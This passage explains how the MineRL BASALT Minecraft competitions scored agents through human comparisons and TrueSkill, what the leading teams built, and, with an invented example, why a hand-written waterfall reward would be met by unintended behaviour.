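With no reward function to score the agents, the organisers asked people to compare them. For each match, they showed a judge videos of two agents, and the judge decided which had done better or called a draw. Both agents started in the same world because an agent that starts beside a cave has a much easier task than one that starts in the middle of a plain.

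In 2021, website visitors and competitors made the comparisons for a public ranking during the contest, and paid contractors made those for the final result. In 2022, the organisers used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers had to pass a quiz about Minecraft and give a reason for each judgment.

The organisers turned the verdicts into ratings with *TrueSkill*, a system that Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published in 2006. It describes the skill of each agent by an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ. It also assumes that an agent performs better on some occasions than on others, and a number β sets how much. (This is not the β of the choice formula.) If we ignore draws, the predicted probability that agent A beats agent B is

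$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

The function Φ comes from the bell curve and turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for 0, 0.84 for 1 and 0.98 for 2.

TrueSkill usually starts every agent with a skill estimate of μ = 25 and an uncertainty of σ = 8.33, with β = 4.17. According to Shah and colleagues' retrospective, σ had typically fallen to around 0.7 by the end of the 2021 evaluation. If agent A then has a μ of 27 and agent B has 25, A should win about 63 percent of their matches. If the judges had hardly seen either agent and both uncertainties were still 8.33, the same two-point lead would give A only a 56 percent chance.

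A win raises the winner's estimate, lowers the loser's and makes both less uncertain. With the usual settings, the first match between two new agents moves their ratings from 25 to about 29 and 21. Once σ falls to 0.7, a single verdict moves a rating by less than a tenth of a point. A draw is evidence that the two performances were close, so TrueSkill moves the ratings towards each other. The organisers planned to pick the most informative matches. In 2021 they needed thousands of comparisons before the ranking was reasonably stable.

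TrueSkill uses much the same idea as the formula behind the backflip's reward model, with a bell curve instead of exponentials. But it gives each finished agent a single rating, and no agent trains on that rating.

An uncertainty of 0.7 is fairly large if two agents' ratings are close. The difference between two such ratings has an uncertainty of √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 0.99. If A leads by one point, B still has roughly a one-in-six chance of being better.

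### One score from four tasks

Each agent gets a separate rating on each task, and the organisers had to combine each team's four ratings into a single score. Adding them up would give the most weight to the task with the widest spread of ratings. A common solution is to subtract each task's mean rating and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the ratings typically lie from their mean. This gives every task the same spread.

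It fails when all the agents do about equally well or badly. In the invented example below, the four agents differ clearly at finding caves, but their houses are all about equally bad.

| Agent | Cave rating | House rating | Average with plain normalisation | Average with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 24.9 | −0.04 | 0.62 |
| B | 26 | 25.0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| C | 24 | 25.0 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
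| D | 22 | 25.1 | 0.04 | −0.62 |

The standard deviation is 2.24 for the caves and only 0.07 for the houses. Agent D's lead of a tenth of a point on the house task therefore becomes a score of 1.41, more than agent A gets for being three points above the mean at finding caves, so D finishes ahead of A overall. Each rating has an uncertainty of about 0.7, so D's lead is almost certainly luck.

The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1. If *x* is an agent's rating on a task, *m* the mean of all ratings on that task and *s* their standard deviation, the score is

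$$\frac{x - m}{\max(s, 1)}$$

The cave scores in the example don't change, because 2.24 is more than 1. The house scores shrink to between −0.1 and 0.1, and A comes first.

This floor determined who won in 2021. Without it, the winning team, KAIROS, would have come fourth and the runner-up, obsidian, first. In the published scores, the standard deviation of the house ratings is only about 0.09, and those of the cave and pen ratings are also below 1. Only the waterfall ratings, where KAIROS had done very well, were spread widely enough for the floor to make no difference.

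The organisers had a good reason not to stretch the house ratings. All of them, including their own baseline agent's, lay within 0.3 points of each other, less than half the typical uncertainty of one rating. But the floor also reduced the weight of the cave and pen ratings, which did contain real differences. So a scoring convention affected the order at the top about as much as the agents' behaviour did.

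### What human scoring costs

Shah and colleagues estimate in their proposal that comparing the agents from one submission costs about $100. That is cheap for a final result but too expensive for every new version of an agent. To test a change, BASALT competitors had to find people to watch videos, whereas a reward function would have let them test it overnight.

In 2021, the organisers tried to close this gap with the public ranking. They planned to have competitors spend an hour or two comparing other teams' agents on all four tasks in exchange for submitting their own, and they raffled off $500 among the people who provided comparisons. The public ranking didn't attract enough comparisons, and the final ranking turned out completely different from it. The retrospective lists this among the likely reasons why fewer people took part than in MineRL Diamond. For 2022, the organisers replaced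 the public comparisons with their own quick grade from 1 to 5, based on a single recording, and used it only as a rough guide during the contest.

Competitors could test their methods on other Minecraft tasks that have a reward, such as chopping trees, using a synthetic labeller to answer the comparisons. These tests can reveal mistakes in the code, but not whether an agent builds better houses.

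Shah sees the lack of a score as partly an advantage. On older benchmarks, researchers adjust their algorithms' settings until the hidden reward goes up, which nobody could do on a real task without a reward. They may overestimate how well their methods would do on such tasks. BASALT makes this kind of tuning much harder because it has no score to check, though this also makes real progress harder to see.

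The verdicts are also noisy, especially when the agents are similar. In 2021, judges called a draw in 80 percent of matches. According to the retrospective, a second evaluation might well have put the top three teams in a different order, though all three were far ahead of the rest. In 2022, draws fell to between 28 percent for the cave task and 44 percent for the pen task. Milani and colleagues note that the drop may reflect the switch from contractors to Mechanical Turk workers as judges, as well as better agents.

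Asking the workers for reasons helped the organisers identify careless answers. They discarded 417 answers because the reasons were duplicates, irrelevant or otherwise poor, which left 3,049 from 65 people. About one answer in eight was unusable, even though the workers had at least 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate above 99 percent.

Repeating the evaluation wouldn't give exactly the same numbers, because people don't always judge the same pair of videos the same way. With enough matches, though, human scoring can reproduce a result approximately, which the organisers distinguish from replicating it exactly. The numbers also don't show why an agent did badly, so the proposal has judges answer extra questions about specific features of its behaviour. Their verdicts may still depend on features the questions don't cover.

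More matches reduce noise but don't correct a bias the judges share. Judges might, for example, give too much weight to a pretty view and too little to a trampled farm. The organisers weren't very concerned about this, because they wanted competitors to aim for what the judges would prefer, not what the organisers cared about. They add that in real applications, somebody would have to check that the judges' verdicts match what is valuable.

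This makes the judges the final authority on what counts as good, a role the organisers had criticised reward functions for filling. It is less dangerous here than it was for the robot hand, which trained on its judges' verdicts. BASALT's final judges only chose among finished agents, so the agents could not adapt to the judges' blind spots. Competitors could still have designed agents to exploit those blind spots, for instance by programming a flattering camera angle, though finding a flattering angle was part of the waterfall task.

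The ratings are also comparable only within the group of agents that produced them. The organisers' baseline agent averaged −0.21 in 2021 and −0.32 in 2022, even though the 2022 baseline built on VPT (Video PreTraining), a model that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft and that could already navigate the game's worlds. The score fell because the comparison group had changed. In 2022, the organisers also recorded two expert players in the same ten worlds as the agents and included them in the comparisons. Their scores show how far that year's agents were from human play, and future organisers could make ratings comparable across years by showing judges the same recordings again.

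## What the BASALT competitors built

The BASALT rules allowed almost any method, so the entries differed a good deal in what the agents learned from people. All six teams that finished in the top three in 2021 and 2022 used demonstrations, and three of them also wrote rules for how a task should proceed. None submitted an agent that had learned from people's comparisons, the kind of feedback used to train the Hopper to backflip.

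In 2021 the organisers provided 40 to 80 demonstrations per task, some of them unsuccessful, and a baseline agent that used *behavioural cloning*, which means training a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took in each situation. Cloning is simple, but small mistakes can take the agent somewhere no demonstrator went, such as the bottom of a lake, where the demonstrations are little help. According to Shah and colleagues, only about five teams that year used their own method instead of modifying or extending the baseline.

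### Labelled images and scripts

KAIROS, the winner in 2021, was a team from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities. It first tried to train an agent to do whole tasks (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*). Cloning worked poorly with so few demonstrations. The team also tried adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrators' and the agent is rewarded when that network fails. Adversarial imitation needed more computing than the rules allowed.

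KAIROS then divided each task into steps. People labelled 81,888 frames from the demonstration videos with descriptions such as "inside a cave", "animals in view" or "open space". A neural network learned to assign these labels to the 64-by-64-pixel images the agent receives. More than half of the labels were for frames showing nothing relevant, and only 1.3 percent were for the inside of a cave, so the team trained the network on the rare labels more often.

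A hand-written program used the labels to decide what the agent should do next. For the animal pen, it worked like this:

1. A cloned policy walks the agent around until the network recognises an open space.
2. A script builds the pen by repeating the actions of a person in one of the demonstrations.
3. The agent walks to the nearest place where it has seen animals and holds out food.
4. It leads the animals back into the pen, leaves, turns around and throws the snowball that ends the attempt.

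The agent needs its position to find its way back, but the competition didn't provide it, so the team calculated it from the agent's actions. A player walks at 4.317 metres per second and a frame lasts 0.05 seconds, so each frame of walking forward adds about 0.216 metres. If the agent is stuck behind an obstacle, the calculated position keeps changing while the agent stands still, and the animals on its map end up in the wrong place.

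The cloned policy handled only walking, because the team had removed every other action from the demonstrations. The labels described what was on the screen and gave little information about how well the agent was doing. The team wrote its idea of a good pen into the script rather than giving the agent comparisons between pens.

KAIROS scored 0.67 on average and won the prize for the most human-like agent. Goecks and colleagues ran their own comparison to find out which parts had helped. Seven judges filled in 268 forms, each comparing two videos of the same task. The agents' TrueSkill ratings, averaged over the four tasks, were as follows.

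| Agent | Better at the task | Faster | More human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 20.3 | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| "Engineered" | 24.2 | 26.9 | 26.0 |
| Hybrid (the KAIROS entry) | 25.5 | 27.6 | 26.9 |
| Human demonstrators | 32.6 | 28.4 | 36.4 |

As Goecks and colleagues describe it, the engineered agent differed from the hybrid only in walking at random instead of using the cloned policy. It still used the network trained on the labelled images, although they present it as purely hand-designed. The table therefore shows that labels and scripts together added about four points to cloning, and that learned walking added a little over one more. If we treat the tasks as independent, the reported uncertainties leave roughly a one-in-ten chance that learned walking didn't help.

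The benefit also depended on the task. For caves, which mostly require walking, cloning alone and the engineered agent both rated 24.3, and the hybrid rated 25.1. For pens, cloning alone rated 21.9, the engineered agent 23.6 and the hybrid 26.5. For houses, the engineered agent did better than the hybrid, with 25.8 against 23.8.

The agent that learned everything from people looked the least human. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to its lacking the script that got the other agents out of the water. Without that script, it could get stuck swimming in a pond, which made it look less like a person.

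These results come from the winning team's test of its own agent, with few judges. They show that labels and scripts beat simple cloning from a small set of demonstrations, but they don't rule out a better way of learning from those demonstrations.

### Demonstrations alone

The runner-up, Obsidian, scored 0.61 without scripts for the steps of a task and without any labels. It used *IQ-Learn* (Inverse Q-Learning), an algorithm published in 2021. IQ-Learn estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward that an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts well afterwards. An agent that knows these values has a policy, since it can choose actions with a high value. The values also imply a reward for each step:

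$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

Here *V*(*s′*) is the value of the next situation, and γ is the discount for later rewards. If walking forward has a value of 10, the next situation also has a value of 10 and γ is 0.99, then the reward for the step is 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1. Training adjusts the values so that the demonstrators' steps have high rewards compared with the alternatives. The method needs no hand-written reward and no second network to judge the agent.

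Cloning only copies what a demonstrator did in a given situation, while IQ-Learn also takes into account what an action leads to. Obsidian's agent trained in the game as well as on the recordings, so it could learn from mistakes no demonstrator had made. Its network also had memory, and Shah and colleagues credit this with behaviour such as swimming, which requires repeating the same action for many steps.

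Obsidian used the same approach on every task and changed only details such as the available items, the size of the network and the length of training. The agent tended to end its attempts too early, so the team kept one hand-written rule that let the agent stop only when the policy was sufficiently confident.

This agent came first on caves and second on pens, and its average was only 0.06 below KAIROS's. So a team could do well in 2021 without scripts, but it needed a considerably better learning algorithm than cloning.

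### A reward model that predicted the wrong thing well

NotYourRL, which came third with 0.55, set out to use comparisons. It followed a 2018 method by Borja Ibarz and colleagues that first trains an agent on demonstrations and then improves it with a reward model, much like the one for the backflip. The team didn't have time to collect human judgements, so a program generated the answers from three rules:

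- A clip of a human demonstrator beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of a policy that acts at random.
- A clip from later in an attempt beats an earlier one.

The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks, but training the agent on this reward didn't visibly improve its behaviour. The team instead submitted the agent that had learned only from demonstrations.

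A model can satisfy the first two rules without detecting caves or pens, because a random policy moves the camera much more jerkily than a human player. The real proportions aren't known, but suppose two thirds of the pairs compared different kinds of player and the rest compared early clips with late ones. A model that always identified the player and chose at random on the other pairs would be right 83 percent of the time. Its reward would encourage the agent to move the camera smoothly, which the agent was already learning from the demonstrations.

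The rules can also rank clips incorrectly. They rank a demonstrator's first seconds on open grass above a clip of the agent standing in a cave. If the agent walks into a cave and out again, they rank the clip of it outside above the clip of it inside.

The NotYourRL result is good evidence that a reward model can predict comparisons accurately and still be useless for training. The comparisons have to contain information about the task, and accuracy doesn't measure whether they do. The result is almost no evidence about human comparisons, because none of the comparisons came from people. The team believed human feedback would most likely have helped, but they didn't test this. They also judged the agent by eye, so they could have missed a small improvement.

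Despite this result, a program can sometimes derive useful comparisons from demonstrations. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) inferred comparisons this way and used them to train an agent to chop down trees in Minecraft. The method may suit this task because chopping a tree takes only seconds and a single clip can show most of what matters.

None of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback (answers people give while the agent trains), so their entries needed none of the ten hours of feedback allowed for retraining.

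### Learning Minecraft from video

VPT gave competitors a different starting point in 2022. There is an enormous amount of Minecraft video online, but it shows only the screen, and cloning also requires the player's key presses and mouse movements.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved this with an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that works out a player's action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting the action from earlier frames alone, which requires guessing what the player wants. If the view has turned left in the following frame, for example, the player must have moved the mouse left. OpenAI paid contractors to play, recorded their actions, and trained the network on 1,962 hours of these recordings. The network then correctly identified about 91 percent of key presses in recordings it hadn't trained on.

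The researchers used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video with actions, then trained a policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning. The largest version has half a billion adjustable weights and took about nine days to train on 720 graphics processors. No person had to judge any of the behaviour. Later experiments suggested that much less of the contractors' play, only 100 hours, would have been nearly as good.

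Without further training, VPT can chop trees, swim, hunt animals and cross rough ground. It is much less productive than a person, averaging 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It also can't reliably follow instructions such as "build a pen".

Baker and colleagues therefore tested ways of adapting it. After they trained it to imitate recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a simple house, the model made 213 times as many crafting tables as before. They didn't ask anyone to judge the houses. They also adapted a smaller version with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It obtained the pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute attempts, compared with 12 percent for people. An agent that started from random weights got almost no reward.

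That run took about 1.3 million attempts, or more than twenty years of play at normal speed. The researchers also had to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, it lost skills such as making a wooden pickaxe before it reached the stage where those skills earned reward.

In 2022, the BASALT organisers gave every team VPT and many more demonstrations. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) later published the demonstrations and the judges' comparisons as the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD). It contains nearly 14,000 videos, totalling 361 hours, of people doing the four tasks.

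According to Milani and colleagues, all the 2022 agents could navigate the Minecraft world. They differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and whether their actions were coherent, so navigating well no longer gave a team much of an advantage.

### The leading entries of 2022

The table gives the average scores of the entries discussed here. All the agents except the random one started from VPT.

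| Player | What came from people, besides VPT | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Demonstrations, about 26,000 labelled images and scripts | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Demonstrations | 0.13 |
| voggite | Demonstrations and a few hand-written rules | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | Demonstrations | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Demonstrations and comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Demonstrations and comparisons | −0.38 |
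| Random agent | | −1.35 |

The 2022 retrospective gives GoUp's score as 2.09 in its text, but the four task scores in its table average 0.73. The BEDD paper repeats the lower figure.

The winning team, GoUp, came from the Chinese games company NetEase and took much the same approach as KAIROS had the year before. It noticed that in every task the agent walks around, looks for a target and then does something there. VPT, adapted to the cave demonstrations, controlled the walking. Networks trained on hand-labelled images detected the targets, and scripts handled most of the rest.

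The team trained its networks on a fairly modest set of labelled images: 10,000 for caves and holes, 10,000 for flat ground, 4,000 for animals and 1,750 for mountain tops. It didn't fully trust the networks, so when one detected flat ground, a script moved the agent and checked how the picture changed. The agent could then level the ground by digging or placing blocks, and if that failed, it looked elsewhere.

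For the house task, GoUp wrote fixed sequences of actions that put up pillars, walls and doors. The agent used straight lines in the picture to adjust the direction it was facing, since a small error in the angle can put a block in the wrong place. GoUp scored 1.11, the next best team scored 0.04, and the two human players scored above 2.2. GoUp's result was a real advance on 2021, when nobody had made much progress on houses, but it relied on the team's own knowledge of how to build one.

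UniTeam, from universities in Finland, Germany and India, beat GoUp on caves by 0.56 to 0.31. It didn't train a policy for the tasks at all. Its agent uses VPT to turn the last few seconds of play into a list of numbers and searches the demonstrations for the moment with the most similar list. It measures the difference between two lists *x* and *y* by adding up the gaps between their entries:

$$d(x,y) = \sum_i |x_i - y_i|$$

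The agent then copies what the demonstrator did next. It searches again when the two situations become too different, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds). For example, an agent at the edge of a forest copies a demonstrator who walked from a similar edge towards a hillside, until its view no longer resembles the demonstrator's.

Copying one demonstrator for several seconds avoids a problem with ordinary cloning, which has to fit all the demonstrators at once. If half of them go left around a pond and half go right, a cloned policy may keep switching between the two, whereas an agent that copies one person will get around the pond.

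Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) tested the idea further in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, using only 100 of the 5,466 cave demonstrations. Their agent found a cave in 40 percent of attempts. VPT models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations by behavioral cloning found one in 15 to 30 percent of attempts, with the larger models doing better.

These figures come from a network that recognises caves in the picture, and an attempt counted as a success if the agent stayed in a cave for more than five seconds. Malato and colleagues had also removed the action that ends an attempt, because they expected cloned agents to ignore it or use it wrongly. The test therefore measures whether the agent finds a cave, but not whether it recognises that it has found one, which the BASALT task also requires. Members of the team later returned to human judgements in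 *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), which reports that their method clearly beat the other agents except the purely scripted ones.

The third-placed team, voggite, tried to fix another weakness of cloning. People press Escape once per demonstration, to end the attempt, and a cave demonstration lasts about a minute, or 1,200 steps. A policy that has learned only how often people press Escape will press it with a probability of 1 in 1,200 at each step, so it will end its attempts after a minute on average, wherever it is.

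To counter this, voggite gave rare actions more weight in training. The team also wrote rules for what should follow some of these actions. For instance, one rule makes the agent less likely to walk forward once it begins to build. These rules are much less detailed than GoUp's scripts, but they contain the same sort of knowledge about how the task proceeds.

### Two teams that used comparisons

KAIROS entered again in 2022 with several of the same members and dropped the scripts that had won the year before. Its new algorithm, Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL), combined Obsidian's method with Christiano and colleagues'. People compared videos of the agent in training, and a reward model built on VPT learned to predict their answers, using the same formula as for the backflip. The agent learned to imitate the demonstrators and earn the predicted reward at the same time. Two penalties discouraged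 it from departing from the demonstrations or changing too much in one update.

KABasalt, a team based in Karlsruhe, planned to pre-train its agent on demonstrations and then improve it with a reward model trained on comparisons. The team spent much of its effort making VPT run with standard reinforcement learning software. Milani and colleagues describe this integration as the team's main contribution.

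Both agents finished slightly below the cloning baseline, KAIROS by 0.04 and KABasalt by 0.06. These gaps are too small to conclude that the comparisons did harm, but the scores show no noticeable benefit from either agent's additional training. KAIROS did slightly better than the baseline on caves and houses and slightly worse on the other two tasks.

The organisers expected some teams to do well without using the techniques the competition was meant to promote, so they let each of their advisers award $1,000 for a research contribution. KABasalt got two of these prizes, UniTeam two and KAIROS one. Milani and colleagues cite KAIROS as a team that followed the intent of the competition and ranked lower as a result.

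### Why the comparisons added so little

Competitors could use up to ten hours of live feedback, or two and a half hours per task. The number of comparisons a person could make in that time depends on the length of the clips. At the backflip's pace of about four seconds per answer, a person could make 2,250, more than twice as many as the Hopper needed. But a clip of a second and a half seldom shows whether an animal pen is being built well. When judges compared whole attempts for the final ranking, 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours, or just over five minutes each, including time spent writing reasons and answering further questions. At that pace, a person could make only 28 comparisons per task.

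The limit also favoured human help that could be prepared before training. According to AIcrowd, it applied to feedback that people give while the agent trains, and teams could separately upload up to 30 megabytes of data they had prepared. Labels for existing videos take up very little space. At one label per second, the 82,000 labels that KAIROS used in 2021 would have taken nearly 23 hours of work. People can't prepare comparisons of an agent's latest behaviour in advance, because that behaviour doesn't exist until training has begun.

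The computing budget was probably a more serious obstacle. A team had four days on a single K80, a graphics processor from 2014, to train its agents for all four tasks. OpenAI had used 720 newer processors for nine days just to create VPT. Even with a good reward model, an agent needs a lot of practice, as the Hopper did. An agent playing at normal speed can make 288 five-minute attempts in a day. OpenAI's diamond run took more than a million ten-minute attempts, with an exact reward for every stage.

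Obsidian's result suggests that the computing limit wasn't the only obstacle. Its agent also practised in the game, on comparable hardware, and did very well. But Obsidian didn't have to train VPT, which Milani and colleagues' BEDD paper describes as difficult to adapt to new tasks because of its size. So the limit seems to have ruled out long practice with a very large network, which the two comparison teams were attempting.

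There is some evidence that software problems explain KABasalt's scores. The retrospective mentions incompatible interfaces and says that the team was still developing its solution afterwards. Both scores were also close to the baseline, as they would be if the additional training had barely changed an agent that already imitated the demonstrators. If people's comparisons had pushed the agents towards bad behaviour, we might expect scores well below the baseline.

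The tasks themselves made learning from comparisons harder. A backflip takes a second or so, and the Hopper could repeat it many times in one attempt. Success at building a pen depends on a few actions, such as closing the last gap in the fence, among as many as 6,000 steps. If a judge prefers one whole attempt to another, the reward model has to work out which of those steps mattered. The agent also has to close a pen occasionally before a judge can prefer a clip of it doing so. Scripts avoid that difficulty by closing the pen every time, and demonstrations avoid it by including the decisive action from the start, though cloning may still give that action too little weight.

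No team had a score to guide its work, and this probably hurt the comparison teams more than the others. The organisers' rough grade could hardly show whether a new reward model was slightly better than the last. When a script puts a wall in the wrong place, the programmer can watch the video and correct the script. When an agent trained on comparisons wanders off, the cause may be the judges' answers, the reward model, too little practice or a mistake in the code, and the video looks much the same in each case. NotYourRL had this problem in 2021 with a reward model that was right four times out of five. Baker and colleagues had a related problem even with items they could count. VPT's prediction error wasn't a consistent guide to how well it played, and they say this often slowed their progress.

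## The waterfall task from description to verdict

A competitor who wanted a score could have tried to write one. The waterfall task is a good candidate because its description is short: build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues expected judges to consider whether the agent had made a waterfall and how pleasing its picture was. The first seems like something a program could check.

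### An attempt at a reward

The reward function below is an invented exercise, not one that any competitor or organiser proposed. Suppose a programmer may use all the information inside the game, which the contest rules forbade, and gives the agent a single reward at the end of its attempt:

$$R = P + \frac{H}{10} + V + B$$

- *P* is 1 if the agent has emptied its water bucket, and 0 otherwise.
- *H* is the number of blocks that the water falls.
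- *V* is 1 if there is water in the last frame, and 0 otherwise.
- *B* is the beauty of the last frame, from 0 to 1.

Each term corresponds to something in the description, but an agent can earn each of them and still disappoint a judge.

| Term | Behaviour that earns it | Why a judge would object |
|---|---|---|
| Water placed | The agent empties its bucket on flat ground | It has made a puddle |
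| Height of the fall | The agent stacks its 20 cobblestones into a bare pillar and pours the water off the top | The fall is high and ugly |
| Water in view | The agent walks to a lake and ends the attempt facing it | It hasn't built anything |
| Beauty of the picture | The agent photographs a valley at sunset, with its waterfall out of sight behind a hill | It is a lovely picture of something else |

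The weights are also a problem. A waterfall that drops eight blocks from a natural ledge, photographed from across the valley, scores 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8 before beauty is counted. The bare pillar scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Beauty adds at most 1, so the natural waterfall can reach only 3.8, and the pillar scores higher even if its picture gets 0 for beauty.

The programmer can fix some of this by limiting the height bonus to ten blocks, which reduces the pillar's reward to 3, and by counting only water from the agent's own bucket, which rules out the lake. But the outcome then depends more on *B*. With the height limit, the natural waterfall wins if its picture scores just over 0.2 more than the pillar's.

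*B* is also the hardest term to write. If a programmer rewarded plenty of sky, or a waterfall near the middle of the frame, the agent would probably find a dull picture with both. Or people could rate thousands of screenshots and a network could learn to predict their ratings, but then this part of the reward would come from human judgements.

Researchers have used simpler versions of the other terms. KAIROS trained its image network on labels including "good_waterfall_view", which Goecks and colleagues define as a frame in which the agent sees water, so even a lake would qualify. The team's published script for the waterfall doesn't rely on this label.

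In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues use the number of right-clicks as a proxy for the number of blocks placed. They suggest watching this number during training, because an agent that never right-clicks is unlikely to have built anything. But they warn against rewarding right-clicks, since an agent could click repeatedly with nothing in its hand.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) replaces the judges' verdict with a written test. The paper calls the BASALT criteria "intentionally fuzzy" and, for fairness, evaluates agents on objective criteria in the worlds of the 2022 contest. An attempt at the waterfall task succeeds if the agent places its water and has the waterfall in view in the final frame, which is roughly *P* and *V* without height or beauty. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can carry out the steps in order, and other researchers can apply it without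 hiring judges. But a trickle in a dull picture passes as easily as a magnificent waterfall, so training an agent to pass the test would not push it to make anything better.

### From finding waterfalls to making them

The organisers' first cloning baseline, from 2021, learned to go near waterfalls but didn't usually make one. Shah and colleagues presume that it went there to take pictures, and that it seldom poured water because pouring is a tiny fraction of the recorded actions. Waterfall demonstrations for the 2022 contest averaged 84 seconds, or 1,680 steps, and emptying the bucket takes one click. A policy that never pours can therefore still predict almost every recorded action correctly.

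The baseline copied the common parts of the demonstrations, such as walking and looking at water, and missed the rare action that mattered most. Its behavior looks like that of the agent in the table that photographs a lake, but the cause is different because the baseline had no reward to exploit.

After pouring its water, an agent still has to photograph the waterfall. Shah and colleagues report that the memory in Obsidian's network allowed the agent to stay near its waterfall and end the attempt instead of wandering off, and that this often made the difference between success and failure. Training the network on longer stretches of play helped particularly on this task.

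Memory was still a problem the following year. According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), VPT agents adapted to the waterfall, pen and house tasks could not remember enough of the recent past to carry out long plans. One of voggite's hand-written rules helps by making the agent more likely to start climbing down the mountain to take the picture once it has used the bucket.

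KAIROS relied much less on learning. A cloned policy walked the agent into the mountains until the image network detected that it was at the top of one, looking at a drop. A script then made the agent stack extra blocks to raise the waterfall, look down, empty the bucket, walk away from the water, turn around and throw the snowball that took the picture. The script covers the first three terms of the invented reward but does not assess whether the picture is any good.

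The judges liked the results. The table gives the waterfall scores of the players discussed here. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Player | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 2.81 | −0.32 |
| Obsidian | 0.21 | |
| GoUp | | 1.21 |
| voggite | | 0.43 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Random agent | | −1.29 |
| Two expert players | | 1.94 and 2.42 |

A score of 2.81 is close to the highest possible, because with eleven entries a score normalised in this way can't go much above 3, and it reaches that limit only if the other ten entries are all equal. So the judges put KAIROS far ahead and saw fairly small differences among the rest. Most of the other agents probably couldn't reliably make a waterfall and take a picture of it, in which case an agent could win by a wide margin without being able to tell what looks beautiful.

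Without its scripts, KAIROS scored slightly below the cloning baseline in 2022. GoUp, which did use scripts, scored 0.73 below the lower-rated human expert on this task. On the other three tasks, the smallest gap between any agent and the lower-rated expert was 1.17, for the house.

### Did an agent beat people in 2021?

Goecks and colleagues compared their agent with recordings of human demonstrators on the waterfall task, and the agent received a higher rating, 26.5 to 24.4. In direct comparisons, judges considered the agent better at the task 70 percent of the time, faster 90 percent and more human-like 60 percent.

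These percentages are based on very few answers. The team's 268 forms covered four tasks with six possible pairings of players on each, or about eleven forms per pairing, so 70 percent means seven or eight forms. The two ratings also have uncertainties of 1.4 and 1.6, so there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the demonstrators were actually the better players.

The demonstrators were also a weak standard. Goecks and colleagues attribute their agent's lead partly to demonstrators not always being able or willing to do the task as described. People took longer to find a good spot for the waterfall, which counted against them when judges decided who was faster. But choosing a good spot is part of making a beautiful waterfall.

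The picture quality may have mattered most. The judges watched recordings of 64 by 64 pixels enlarged to 512 by 512. They could probably see whether there was a waterfall, but the recordings would have lost much of what makes a view scenic. In 2022, two experts played in the same worlds as the agents, and both beat every agent. That result is a much better guide to how agents compare with people.

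### What 65 judges said about the waterfalls

The judges' answers in BEDD, the organisers' dataset, give more detail than a score of 1.21 about what was wrong with GoUp's waterfalls. The dataset contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers, including 682 about waterfalls. The comparisons cover 17 players: agents from 13 teams, the cloning baseline, the random agent and the two experts.

For every pair of waterfall videos, a judge first answered two yes-or-no questions about each player:

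- Did the player create a waterfall?
- Did the player end the video while looking at a waterfall that a player had built?

The judge then said which player had moved more efficiently, chosen the better location, taken the better picture and seemed more human-like. If neither player had made a waterfall, the judge was supposed to call location a draw. Finally, the judge picked the better player overall, or a draw, and gave a reason of at least 100 characters. Including the extra questions, the 3,049 comparisons yielded 27,905 answers.

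The two yes-or-no questions resemble the terms *P* and *V*, but the second closes the lake loophole by specifying a waterfall that a player had built. The questions about location and picture cover much of what *B* was meant to measure. No question covers the height or beauty of the waterfall itself, though a judge could still consider both in the overall verdict.

The judges' form still described players taking the picture by throwing a snowball, as in the previous year, although in 2022 they pressed Escape. This may have confused a few judges, but the second question should have limited the effect because it was about what was on the screen when the video ended.

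Milani and colleagues found that GoUp made waterfalls at a rate close to the human players' but did worse on every other criterion, including location and picture. The researchers point out that anyone who had checked only whether the agent made a waterfall would have missed these shortcomings.

So GoUp had largely solved the part of the task that is easy to define, and most of the remaining gap between it and the experts was in the part that had to go into *B*. Its choice of location may be due to its mountain-top network. Only 250 of the network's training images showed a mountain top. A network like this can find a high place to pour water, but it has learned nothing about which high places have a good view.

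This analysis rests on less evidence than the size of the dataset suggests. Milani and colleagues used only comparisons among six players (GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline, the random agent and the two experts), which left 394 comparisons across all four tasks. If the waterfall task made up its usual share, it accounted for about 88 of these, or about six for each pair of players.

The criteria aren't independent either. The same judge answered all the questions about a pair in one sitting, and a judge who notices that one player moves like a person may also rate that player's picture more favorably. This could exaggerate the difference between GoUp and the experts on location and picture, but it can't easily explain why judges still gave GoUp credit for making waterfalls.

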